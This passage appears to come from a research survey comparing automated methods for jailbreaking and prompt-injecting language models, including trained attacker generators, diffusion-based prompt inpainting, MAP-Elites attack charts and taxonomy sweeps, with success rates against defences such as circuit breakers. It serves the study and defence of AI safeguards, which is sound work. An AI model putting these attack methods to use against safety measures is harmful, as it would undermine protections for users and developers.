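Suppose training takes T seconds, a per-prompt search takes s seconds for each prompt, and the trained attacker takes g seconds to write one. Searching for n prompts takes ns seconds, while training an attacker and sampling from it takes T + ng. The two are equal when

n = T/(s − g)

With 600 seconds of training, 60 seconds per search and 1 second per sample, n is about 10.2, so the trained attacker takes less total time from the 11th prompt on. If sampling takes as long as searching, the trained attacker never saves time overall.

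In *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), training the attacker against targets with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours and 12 minutes on average. The trained attacker then wrote a prompt in one or two seconds, while GCG took 20.6 minutes to optimise one suffix. At those speeds, AdvPrompter would take less total time than GCG for 48 or more prompts. For 1,000 prompts, it would need about 17 hours and GCG would need 343.

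The formula counts all prompts, including those that fail, and a prompt from a search is often more likely to work. On Vicuna-7B, 99.1% of GCG's individually optimised suffixes worked, compared with 33.4% of AdvPrompter's single tries on new requests. But three tries with AdvPrompter take only a few seconds, so its lower success rate hardly changes the time comparison.

Lochab and colleagues timed VERA against GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN on 50 HarmBench behaviours, with Vicuna-7B as the target. In 1,250 seconds, VERA found over 5 times as many successful prompts as GPTFuzzer and 2.5 times as many as AutoDAN. When each method generated 100 prompts per behaviour, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN started faster because they need no training, and they finished with slightly more successes. They fell behind VERA only when the team removed the starting templates that already worked unedited. VERA's advantage in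 the timed test therefore comes mostly from generating more prompts in the same time.

The timed test also favored VERA. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, so training, which stops at the first success, was probably short. Researchers can also run Vicuna on their own hardware and send it many prompts at once. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that VERA sends more queries than the other methods and that a commercial interface may have to process them one at a time. VERA's lead would be smaller on such an interface.

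### Queries are a separate cost

A trained attacker still has to send each new prompt to the target to see whether it works. These queries cost money, and the provider may limit them or notice a pattern.

The break-even calculation can use queries instead of seconds. If training uses Q queries, a search uses m queries per success, and the trained attacker succeeds with probability p on each try, the trained attacker breaks even at

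n = Q/(m − 1/p)

successes. VERA's training uses up to 320 queries per behaviour (ten rounds of 32), and PAIR needs about ten queries per success on Vicuna. If VERA's attacker then succeeded on half its tries, it would break even after 40 successes. If it succeeded on one try in ten or fewer, it would never break even, however fast it wrote.

The untrained attacker is another alternative, since it uses no training queries and writes prompts just as fast. In the earlier example with three families of prompts, it needs about 28 tries per success, and an attacker that samples from the posterior needs about three. Counting 320 training queries, the trained attacker would have used fewer queries in total from the 13th success onward.

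Queries can be the tightest constraint in practice. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues trained a reusable attacker in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) and had planned to test it on OpenAI's models. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for red teaming.

An attacker can save queries to the target by training against a different model. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses Llama-Guard-4-12B, a safety classifier that takes less compute to run, and sends nothing to the target until training is over. The attacker then learns what gets past the classifier, which may not get past the target.

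### Generators that carry over to new requests

Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG on the working suffixes that GCG finds and discards. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 for which it found suffixes that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They trained a version of Llama 2 to write a suffix for a given request. AmpleGCG learns by imitating successful attacks, so its training needs no scores from the target beyond those used to collect the suffixes.

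They tested it on 100 other requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each success rate is the share of requests for which at least one suffix worked, and each time is the total for all 100 requests.

| Method | Suffixes per request | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search per request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| The same, keeping all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one search over many requests | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
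| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate searches had failed, which makes such searches look worse than they should. The 257 shared suffixes are a fairer comparison, and they nearly match AmpleGCG. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reusing suffixes across requests, which a fixed list can do without a trained model. AmpleGCG's lead was larger on a second test set with different phrasing and kinds of harm, where it succeeded on 99% of requests and the shared suffixes on 80%.

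The six minutes don't include the time needed to produce the training data. At 122 hours per 100 requests, searching on 445 requests would take roughly 540 hours, so AmpleGCG would save time over separate searches only after handling about 445 new requests.

Kumar and colleagues trained AmpleGCG-Plus on about 5 million pairs instead of 58,000 and used a stricter judge to filter them. With 100 suffixes per request and two judges that had to agree, the share of requests that succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 81% to 90%. On GPT-4, with 200 suffixes, it rose from 6% to as much as 22%. AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests against a version of Llama 2 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. When the team extended that test to all of AdvBench, it succeeded on 10 of 520 requests.

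AdvPrompter also writes suffixes for a given request, but it learns from suffixes that it helps to find. A quick search builds each suffix one token at a time from tokens that AdvPrompter suggests, favoring those that make the target more likely to begin by agreeing and that keep the text readable. AdvPrompter is then trained on these suffixes, which improves its suggestions for the next search. The method requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

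Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter on AdvBench requests held out from training. At least one of ten suffixes worked on 87.5% of the requests to Vicuna-7B and 96.1% of those to Mistral-7B, but on only 7.7% of those to Llama-2-7B. The judge used for these rates checked for typical refusal phrases, and a stricter judge lowered the rates by 10 to 15%.

Training an attacker on many behaviours may affect which attacks it learns. Lochab and colleagues object that one general-purpose attacker, which took 96 hours to train, often falls back on generic exploits and misses weaknesses specific to a behaviour. By contrast, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in early experiments, attackers trained for a single goal typically wrote simpler attacks and exploited errors in the reward more often. The two kinds of attacker may therefore find different weaknesses,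 so a general one can't simply replace many specialised ones to save compute.

### Prompts from a general-purpose diffusion model

Inpainting, the method in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, needs no attack-specific training. A pretrained diffusion model starts from a harmful response and fills in the prompt over 64 steps. This process doesn't use the target model, so an attacker can reuse the same prompts against any number of targets.

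The researchers generated 2,000 prompts for each of the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. Each figure is the share of behaviours that drew at least one harmful response. The "random edits" method makes 2,000 random character-level changes to each request.

| Target | Inpainting | Random edits | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| With circuit breakers | 100% | 77% | 8% |
| With latent adversarial training | 98% | 6% | 20% |
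| With MixAT | 88% | 2% | 1% |

The last three rows show versions of the model that other teams trained to withstand attacks. On GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, 100 prompts per behaviour succeeded on 53% of behaviours, compared with 13% for random edits.

These rates depend heavily on the number of tries and the judge's threshold. Limbach and colleagues retested Inpainting on 40 of the behaviours with 512 tries and a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5. It succeeded on 50% of behaviours for Llama 3 8B and 25% for the version with circuit breakers.

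The argument for why Inpainting works involves a reference distribution, which one can think of as the internet text that most language models learn from. It makes two assumptions. For a given response, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts must be within ε₁ of the reference, measured by total variation distance. For a given prompt, the target's distribution of responses must be within ε₂ of the reference. The chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds is then at least

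1 − (1 − (Q − ε₁))^N

where Q is the share of the reference's prompts for that response whose average harm score, under the reference, exceeds the success threshold by at least ε₂.

If Q is 5% and ε₁ is 3%, then at least 2% of the generated prompts work, and 100 prompts have at least an 87% chance of including one that does. If ε₁ is 5%, the lower bound on the share of prompts that work is zero.

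The second assumption is hard to defend for a safety-trained target, because safety training makes the model refuse where ordinary text would continue. Harm scores can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 and an ε₂ above 0.5, no prompt counts towards Q and the bound is uninformative. The paper argues that the reference can be the safety-trained target itself, which makes ε₂ zero. The diffusion model then has to generate enough of the prompts that still work on that target, and only testing can show whether it does.

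Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, also doubt the first assumption. Developers often filter harmful text out of training data, so a diffusion model may have learned little about which prompts lead to the responses an attacker wants. The success rates suggest that it has learned enough for JailbreakBench, though it may not have for rarer kinds of harm. The quality of the diffusion model clearly matters, since models trained on more text did better against the hardest targets, while versions tuned to answer questions did poorly.

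Limbach and colleagues then trained a diffusion model of this kind with feedback from a target. Their attacker wrote prompts for 60 behaviours, and training made it favour prompts that a judge had scored highly over low-scoring ones. It succeeded on 72% of the 40 other behaviours against circuit breakers, compared with 25% for Inpainting with the same 512 tries. AmpleGCG succeeded on none, with or without circuit breakers, so a generator trained on the weaknesses of 2023 models can be nearly useless against a newer one.

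### When the target refuses everything

VERA and other attackers trained on a target's replies learn little when the target refuses everything. If one in 10,000 of an untrained attacker's prompts would succeed, VERA's 320 training prompts would have about a 3% chance of including a success. VERA succeeded on 38.3% of behaviours against Llama 3 8B, but on only 9.6% when circuit breakers protected the model.

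Training an attacker to imitate successful prompts doesn't avoid the problem, since someone has to find those prompts first. Liao and Sun had to drop 127 of their 445 requests because the search found no suffix that worked on Llama 2.

Training an attacker on a model that is easier to attack can help. Paulus and colleagues first trained AdvPrompter on suffixes optimised against Vicuna-13B, then continued against Llama-2-7B. This raised the share of new requests on which at least one of ten suffixes worked from 7.7% to 46.1%. Limbach and colleagues saw a similar effect when attacking GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter. An attacker trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours, compared with 85.0% for one trained on GLM itself. They suspect that the attacker had more successes to learn from when training on Qwen.

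However, their attackers carried over well only between models of similar robustness, and those trained on weak models did badly against strong ones. An attacker that starts training on an easier model is also likely to over-represent the weaknesses that model shares with the target. This is acceptable for finding jailbreaks, but it makes the attacker's output a worse guide to how common each kind is.

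### Effective prompts that look like gibberish

Most trained attackers favour fluent text, through a prior, a cutoff or a readability penalty. This rules out much of what GCG finds. Paulus and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model chooses among at each step. Against Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12 and GCG's about 92,000. At those perplexities, a 20-token GCG suffix is more than 10⁷⁷ times less probable than an AdvPrompter one. Under a prior with those probabilities, the GCG suffix would have almost no posterior probability, even if it always worked and the AdvPrompter suffix worked once in a thousand tries.

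Kumar and colleagues argue that developers neglect gibberish because people can't write it by hand, so an attacker restricted to fluent text misses the same attacks that developers do. The architecture of language models doesn't limit them to fluent text. When Kumar and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on all their collected suffixes, it succeeded on 96% of requests if it had first learned ordinary language and 74% if it had started from scratch.

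Leaving out gibberish attacks matters little for some products, such as those that filter improbable text. One such filter cut GCG's success rate per behaviour on Vicuna-7B from 65.5% to 21.5%, but VERA's only from 70.0% to 58.9%. However, Liao and Sun got AmpleGCG's suffixes past a filter of this kind on 80% of requests by changing the format of the prompt.

### Releasing a reusable attacker

Anyone can use a published generator to write new attack prompts for any request, without expertise or the hundreds of hours of computing that went into it. A single published jailbreak helps an attacker with only one request, and the developer can train against it.

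Researchers disagree about how much to release. Liao and Sun wrote that they would not release AmpleGCG directly because malicious users could deploy it quickly, yet a footnote in their paper links to the model. Kumar and colleagues ask users to state their affiliation and purpose before downloading AmpleGCG-Plus. Limbach and colleagues plan to release their code and trained attackers without restrictions, but they do not plan to publish the prompts as a dataset, since anyone could use those without skill or computing power.

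Each team argues, perhaps correctly, that its release adds little to what is already available. But Kumar and colleagues cite the earlier releases of GCG and AmpleGCG as a reason why releasing AmpleGCG-Plus is low-risk, and the next team can cite AmpleGCG-Plus in the same way. The argument is more convincing for a generator that works mainly on old models than for one that succeeds on most behaviours against a current commercial system.

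Withholding the generator offers little protection against Inpainting, because anyone who knows the idea can apply it to a public diffusion model. The researchers contacted the providers of AI assistants before releasing their code. They also suggest that developers of diffusion models publish only the versions tuned to answer questions, which are poor at writing attacks.

Defenders also benefit when attacks are easy to generate. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts sampled from a diffusion model to train models to resist attacks.

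### When per-prompt search is the better choice

Per-prompt search is quicker for anyone who needs fewer prompts than the break-even number. One prompt is enough to show that a defence can fail, so training an attacker for 16 hours would be wasteful if a search takes 20 minutes.

The same applies if a developer updates a model every few weeks and the old attacker no longer works, because the attacker must then be retrained for each version. By AdvPrompter's figures, retraining is worthwhile only if a tester wants at least 48 prompts per version.

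Search is also better when queries are limited and a few behaviours matter most. PAIR uses at most 90 queries per behaviour, fewer than VERA uses in three rounds of training.

Access to the target's parameters can also favour search, because gradients provide some guidance even when every reply is a refusal. On the AdvBench requests used for training, GCG's individually optimised suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B 23.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for single tries with AdvPrompter. But GCG succeeded on none of the behaviours in Limbach and colleagues' test against circuit breakers. A tester with the parameters can also combine the two approaches by using a trained AdvPrompter to speed up searches such as GCG.

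## Can attacks be charted by type instead?

Researchers can also list the types of attack they care about and search for a working prompt of each type, filling in a chart with one cell per type. Most methods for this use quality-diversity search, which keeps the best prompt found for each type instead of only the best one overall.

### How MAP-Elites fills a chart

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* for problems such as robot design. The user chooses a score to maximise, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which candidates differ, called descriptors, such as height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells, and the algorithm searches for the best candidate in each cell, such as the fastest tall, heavy robot.

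The search starts with random candidates, scores each one and puts it in the cell that matches its descriptors. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the candidate in it (a mutation).
2. Measure the copy's score and descriptors, which determine the cell it belongs in.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

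Suppose the descriptors are attack style and topic, and the chart already holds a role-play prompt about fraud that scores 0.7. The search rewrites it as encoded text about fraud, and the new version scores 0.4. A search for the single best prompt would probably drop the new version. MAP-Elites stores it because the cell for encoded text about fraud is empty, and replaces it later if the search finds a better prompt of the same type. In GPTFuzzer, prompts that exploit an easy weakness can crowd out the others. MAP-Elites prevents this because prompts compete only within their own type.

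An empty cell is harder to interpret than a full one. Mouret and Clune point out that the search may have failed to find a candidate for it, or that none may exist, since some combinations of height and weight are physically impossible.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its chart has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles.

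Rainbow Teaming changes the order of the steps by choosing the destination cell before mutating a prompt, and it favours cells whose current prompts work poorly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then rewrites a stored prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. The search drops any rewrite whose wording is too close to the original. A judge compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the search keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because no prompt can beat one that has already reached the top of a fixed scale.

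After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 judging. Each cell holds one prompt, so these rates are also the coverage, meaning the share of the 100 types for which the search found a success. They don't count the attempts that failed along the way. (In Kwon and colleagues' comparison with trained attackers, nearly all of Rainbow Teaming's prompts failed.)

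Rainbow Teaming did better than a version that wrote each prompt from scratch and a version that only mutated prompts within their own cells. Prompts from other cells are evidently good starting points. Samvelyan and colleagues had expected this, because a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another.

But if small changes are enough, 92 successful cells may represent far fewer than 92 separate weaknesses. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue more generally, in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, that the best candidates MAP-Elites finds in different cells are likely to lie close together in the space of possible designs, even when they behave differently.

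The labels are also uncertain. Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell first and then rewrites a prompt to fit it, so it needs no classifier to sort prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues count this as an advantage because classifiers make mistakes. But the method doesn't check that the rewritten prompt belongs in its cell, so a prompt labeled with one style may succeed because of traits it kept from its parent's style.

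### More prompts per cell, trained attackers and strategies

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stores many prompts in each cell, keeping every prompt that a small judge scores as at least 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe response. It collected 10,418 prompts against Ministral-8B, while Rainbow Teaming's design allows 100. The extra prompts show how much prompts of the same type vary and could be useful for training, but the chart covers no more types than before.

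Dang and colleagues also report much higher success rates for RainbowPlus. On Gemma-2-9B, 40% to 87% of its prompts succeeded, depending on the dataset that supplied the starting prompts, compared with 3% to 14% for Rainbow Teaming. Some of this difference is probably because Rainbow Teaming keeps its best attempt in every cell even if it fails, while RainbowPlus keeps only prompts that have already passed one judge. The comparison may also understate what Rainbow Teaming can do, because the model that rewrote the prompts had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and the search ran for half as many iterations.

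A chart can also guide the training of attacker models. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train several specialised attackers and reward them both for succeeding and for producing the requested combination of risk category and style. The chart also serves as the replay buffer, so training keeps returning to good prompts of every type. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts that differ in wording or embedding, the goal of earlier trained attackers, may still use the same strategy. They report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over methods such as REINFORCE and GFlowNets. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because only their attackers were trained to produce the types that the coverage measure counts.

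*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) presents a method that evolves strategies instead of text. Each attack combines a strategy, an encoding and a persona, which software assembles into a prompt. A mutation swaps one of these parts for another, so a prompt's strategy and encoding are always known.

Mitra's chart had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 of them. Many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, because the underlying request never changed and so the strategy and encoding probably determined most of the prompt's length.

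The chart did show differences between models. Hypothetical scenarios worked best on GPT-4o mini and direct requests worked best on Gemini 2.0 Flash, both with the text encoded. The best score against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a middling 0.4 for each of the six strategies, so the scores gave the search no direction for improvement.

However, these are older models, and the scores came from checking responses for typical refusal phrases. This method misclassified about 12% of 50 responses checked by hand. The request was also a placeholder with no specific content, so the scores show which disguises avoided a refusal, but not whether the models would have given harmful help.

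### Types without a fixed grid

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, November 2026) groups similar prompts into "species" during the search instead of naming types in advance. This requires a measure of similarity and a rule for forming groups, and the paper tests two of each.

One measure compares the prompts' embeddings, and the other uses a language model to judge whether two prompts imply each other. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to its best member. Under the density rule, a prompt can join through a chain of neighbours, even if the prompts at the two ends have little in common.

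Shelar and Desell applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts.

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species | Share of grouped prompts in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 6% |
| Embedding | Density | 167 | 14% |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 2% |
| Implication | Density | 10 | 96% |

The same collection therefore contains 10 species or 463, depending on the settings. With implication and density, about 81% of the grouped prompts were in a species mostly about a topic other than their own, compared with under 2% with embeddings and density.

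The number of species was also a poor indicator of how well a search worked. In new searches of 2,000 prompts each, the 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 for both density versions, although one version typically ended with 55 species and the other with two. Without the grid, the researcher no longer has to name types, but still decides what counts as a type by choosing the measure and the rule.

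### A map with 625 cells

The most detailed charts so far are in *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026). They use two continuous scales as descriptors. One runs from a direct request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one, and the other from no claim of authority to a strong one. Dividing each scale into 25 steps gives 625 cells.

A language model scores each prompt on both scales to place it in a cell. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rate the target's response for ten categories of harm, and the highest rating becomes the prompt's score. A score above 0.5 counts as harmful. The search starts from 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 queries. Half of its mutations shift a prompt along one of the scales. The others paraphrase it, replace names or nouns, add a suffix or combine it with another prompt.

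Here coverage means the share of cells that contain any prompt, successful or not.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells (coverage) | 394 (63.0%) | 227 (36.3%) | 452 (72.3%) |
| Harmful cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses almost everywhere on the map. GPT-OSS-20B's harmful responses were clustered, mainly among direct requests with little or moderate authority and along the edge of the map with the most authority. Munshi and colleagues conclude that a model's failures form connected regions, which they call basins, instead of isolated points.

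MAP-Elites found more harmful cells than PAIR with the same number of queries. PAIR found 291 on Llama-3-8B and 73 on GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 63.2% of the map, more than MAP-Elites did, but most of those cells were harmless. This is fairly good evidence that a search built to fill a chart finds more harmful cells than one built to find a single jailbreak.

### Problems with the map

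The published figures for GCG on Llama-3-8B are inconsistent. They give a coverage of 7.20%, which is 45 filled cells, but 173 harmful cells. Harmful cells are a subset of filled cells, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or measure something else.

The results for GPT-5-Mini are suspicious in another way. Random prompts, TAP, PAIR and MAP-Elites all peaked at exactly 0.50 on it. GCG, which did not run on GPT-5-Mini, had the same maximum on GPT-OSS-20B. Munshi and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Mini's ceiling to strong safety training. But its average score was 0.47, and a model that refused nearly everything should score close to zero.

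The scoring method may explain the ceiling. Each judge gives a safe or unsafe vote and a confidence score, and the settings weight votes and scores equally. If the confidence score measures how sure a judge is of its vote, two judges that are certain a response is safe would produce 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. One judge that always found harm and another that never did would also produce 0.50. Munshi and colleagues don't give the formula, so neither explanation is certain. If the first is right, GPT-5-Mini may well be as safe as its zero harmful cells suggest, and its average of 0.47 doesn't indicate a moderate level of harm.

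The empty cells are ambiguous too. The settings include a minimum score of 0.05 for empty cells, so a prompt that scores lower presumably can't enter one. Prompts that drew clear refusals would then be missing from the map. This would explain why random prompts filled 33 cells for Llama-3-8B but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, even though a prompt's position doesn't depend on the target. It would also mean that GPT-OSS-20B was safe in some of its empty cells, whereas Munshi and colleagues suggest that the search had trouble reaching them.

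Some of the map's finer structure may come from the model that placed the prompts on it. Language models often give round numbers when they rate something from 0 to 1. If the model used only multiples of 0.05, it would leave four of the 25 rows empty, at about 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78. On Llama-3-8B, Munshi and colleagues describe narrow channels of safer behaviour at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of those rows. They interpret the channels as thresholds at which models recognise authority, but the channels could be gaps in the scoring.

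Finally, repeated searches can give very different maps. Smaller tests of 3,000 queries ran the search three times on each of five other models. The search found an average of 146 harmful cells on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and an average of 85 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

### Can an input defence remove a harmful region?

Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous input defence can eliminate these regions. An input defence filters or rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It is continuous if similar prompts remain similar after it processes them.

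The argument assumes that the defence leaves every harmless prompt unchanged. If a harmful prompt is close to a harmless one, the defence can't move it far, because the harmless neighbour stays where it is. And if the harm score changes only gradually from prompt to prompt, a small move can't lower it much.

Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let D(x) be the prompt after the defence, which stretches distances by a factor of at most K, and let d be the distance from x to the nearest harmless prompt. Then

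f(D(x)) ≥ 0.5 − LKd

The right-hand side is below 0.5, the threshold for harm, so this inequality alone doesn't show that any prompt stays harmful. Munshi and colleagues report that their experiments never violated it, but this is weak evidence. They estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 to 23 for the three defences they tested. With those values, the right-hand side is negative whenever d exceeds about 0.006, which is much less than the 0.04 width of a cell on the map. A harm score can't be negative, so the inequality holds automatically for almost every prompt.

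A region is certain to survive only under a stricter condition:

G > ℓ(K + 1)

G is the gap between the region's lowest score and 0.5, and ℓ is how quickly the score changes along the path on which the defence moves a prompt. The paper's estimate of G is 0.375. For the condition to hold even with the smallest K, ℓ would have to be below about 0.027, roughly 1/250 of the paper's estimate of L. The reported estimates don't include ℓ, so there is no evidence that the condition holds.

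Many real defences don't meet the assumptions either. A filter that blocks some prompts and passes others is not continuous, and a paraphraser changes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The claim also doesn't apply to safety tuning, which changes the model itself, or to filters on the model's output.

Some defences shrank the regions considerably in the experiments. On Llama-3-8B, 76.5% of the harmful cells remained harmful with a filter for improbable text, 70.0% with a paraphraser and 27.3% with a model that rewrote prompts according to written principles. Munshi and colleagues emphasise that, with each defence, about nine in ten of the cells still filled were harmful. But the rewriting model reduced the filled cells from 63.0% of the map to 18.7%, so the number of harmful cells fell from 370 to about 107.

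### Sweeping a published list of techniques

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes a more direct approach to prompt injection, the related attack that plants instructions in an email, web page or other text the model reads. Its method works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy Damianakis and Psounis published earlier. PIAtlas sorts injections by how their text is constructed, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

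For each test scenario, an attacker model writes one injection for every sub-technique, then revises the failed ones using a judge's diagnosis. It requires no training, makes at most 529 attempts and stops at the first success.

Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants that handle tasks such as banking and travel, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They compared it with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies. They also ran a version of AutoPI that skips the taxonomy and keeps refining one standard injection. The success rates are the shares of scenarios in which each method succeeded, using roughly equal compute. The technique counts for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs.

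| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Sub-techniques with a success (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one injection | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but used far fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

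AutoPI writes its injections from the same taxonomy used to measure its coverage, so the comparison could be circular. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 identify the technique in each attacker's successes from the text alone. In samples of 98 successes per attacker, AutoPI still covered the most techniques, with 22.9 to PIMiner's 20.4 and Climbing the Hill's 16.5. By an embedding-based measure that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner's injections were at least as varied as AutoPI's over all scenarios, but AutoPI's were more varied on the scenarios that the standard injection couldn't break. AutoPI's advantage in breadth therefore seems real but smaller than the gap of 31 to 22.

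Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios, using nine techniques, and Climbing the Hill broke five, using seven. These numbers are too small to rank the two.

### The ASPIRE comparison

Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment to show that a search can succeed more often but find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. One search succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24, while another succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The figures come from *ASPIRE*, a study of prompt injection by He, Mitra and colleagues (October 2026).

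ASPIRE combines two language-model experts. The explore expert proposes new kinds of tests, and the exploit expert tries to confirm and extend promising results. The success rates are the share of ASPIRE's tests that succeeded. A vulnerability is a distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the injected text that succeeded in at least one test, so one method that works in three places can count as three vulnerabilities.

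The search that found 24 vulnerabilities used only the exploit expert, and the one that found 81 used only the explore expert. These results support Damianakis and Psounis's point, but part of the gap comes from the design. The exploit expert had little chance to find many kinds of vulnerability because He and colleagues limited it to candidates identified before testing began. With both experts, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities, so a search doesn't always have to succeed less often to find a wider range of vulnerabilities.

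### Coverage depends on the list

The main objection to charts is that they cover only the types their designers thought of, so a search could fill every cell and still miss a weakness that no cell describes. AutoPI, for example, can write strings that look like GCG's gibberish suffixes, but it doesn't optimise them, so it is unlikely to find the ones that work.

Coverage also depends on how finely the list divides attacks into types. The same set of successful AutoPI injections against Qwen3.6-35B covers 100% of PIAtlas's classes, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques.

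High coverage doesn't guarantee that the remaining weaknesses are mild, either. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove this for charts in general, although they study models that grade mathematical reasoning. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they "repaired" each cell that the search had reached. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining one was still 62% as severe as the worst cell at the start. Coverage can limit the average severity, but limiting the worst case also requires knowing how far any possible attack could be from a tested one and how much severity could change over that distance, and a list of types provides neither.

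Shihab and Afrin also distinguish between cells that a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells that someone has repaired and retested. Training a model on one example from a cell doesn't show that the whole cell is safe.

Defenders of charts can reply that named types are useful even if the list is incomplete. Two models tested on the same chart can be compared type by type, and a developer can see which types need more training data and repeat the test on the next version. A chart can also show effects that are not visible in a success rate. In ASPIRE's tests, a defence called MELON lowered the share of successful tests only from 52.4% to 51.0%, but Damianakis and Psounis note that it removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities. Another defence, PI-Guard, lowered the success rate much further, to 42.0%, but removed only 12.5% of them.

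Attackers that learn a distribution, such as VERA or a GFlowNet, work without a list of attack types, so they can produce a kind of prompt that nobody has named, as long as their starting model could plausibly write it. But they output unsorted prompts, so a developer can't tell from them which types are missing.

But a chart doesn't show how common each type is. In the earlier example with three families of prompts, role-play made up half of the posterior. A chart would show only three successful cells, and the number of attempts and successes in each would reflect how the search divided its effort.

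Researchers can combine the two approaches by sampling from a trained attacker and then sorting the results by type, as Damianakis and Psounis did with Climbing the Hill. The share of each type then describes that attacker's output. A list of known types doesn't cover unfamiliar techniques, so someone still has to notice the prompts that fit poorly and add a type for them. Estimating how many types remain unseen requires separate statistical methods.

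## How is the variety of the attacks found measured?

Studies of attacker models usually report an attack success rate and at least one diversity score. The common scores measure how much wording the prompts share, how far apart their embeddings are, how many clusters they form, or how many harm categories they cover. The same prompts can therefore look varied by one score and repetitive by another.

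### Topic, wording and technique

If a developer trained a kitchen assistant never to give out recipes, users' attacks on it could vary in topic (asking for bread, soup or curry), in wording (asking for bread in different sentences), or in technique (such as asking in another language or asking for a story in which a baker explains her work).

A set of attacks can cover many harmful topics and still use only one technique. For example, if a hundred plain requests for different dishes all succeed, the developer learns that the assistant doesn't refuse plain requests, but not whether it would refuse requests framed as stories or written in other languages.

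*RedTopic* (2025) measures topic variety separately. It uses an embedding model to represent the topic of each prompt together with its response, and the score is higher when these topics are less similar on average. Among existing attack methods, those that succeeded more often covered less varied topics, while variety in wording and sentence meaning had little relation to success rate.

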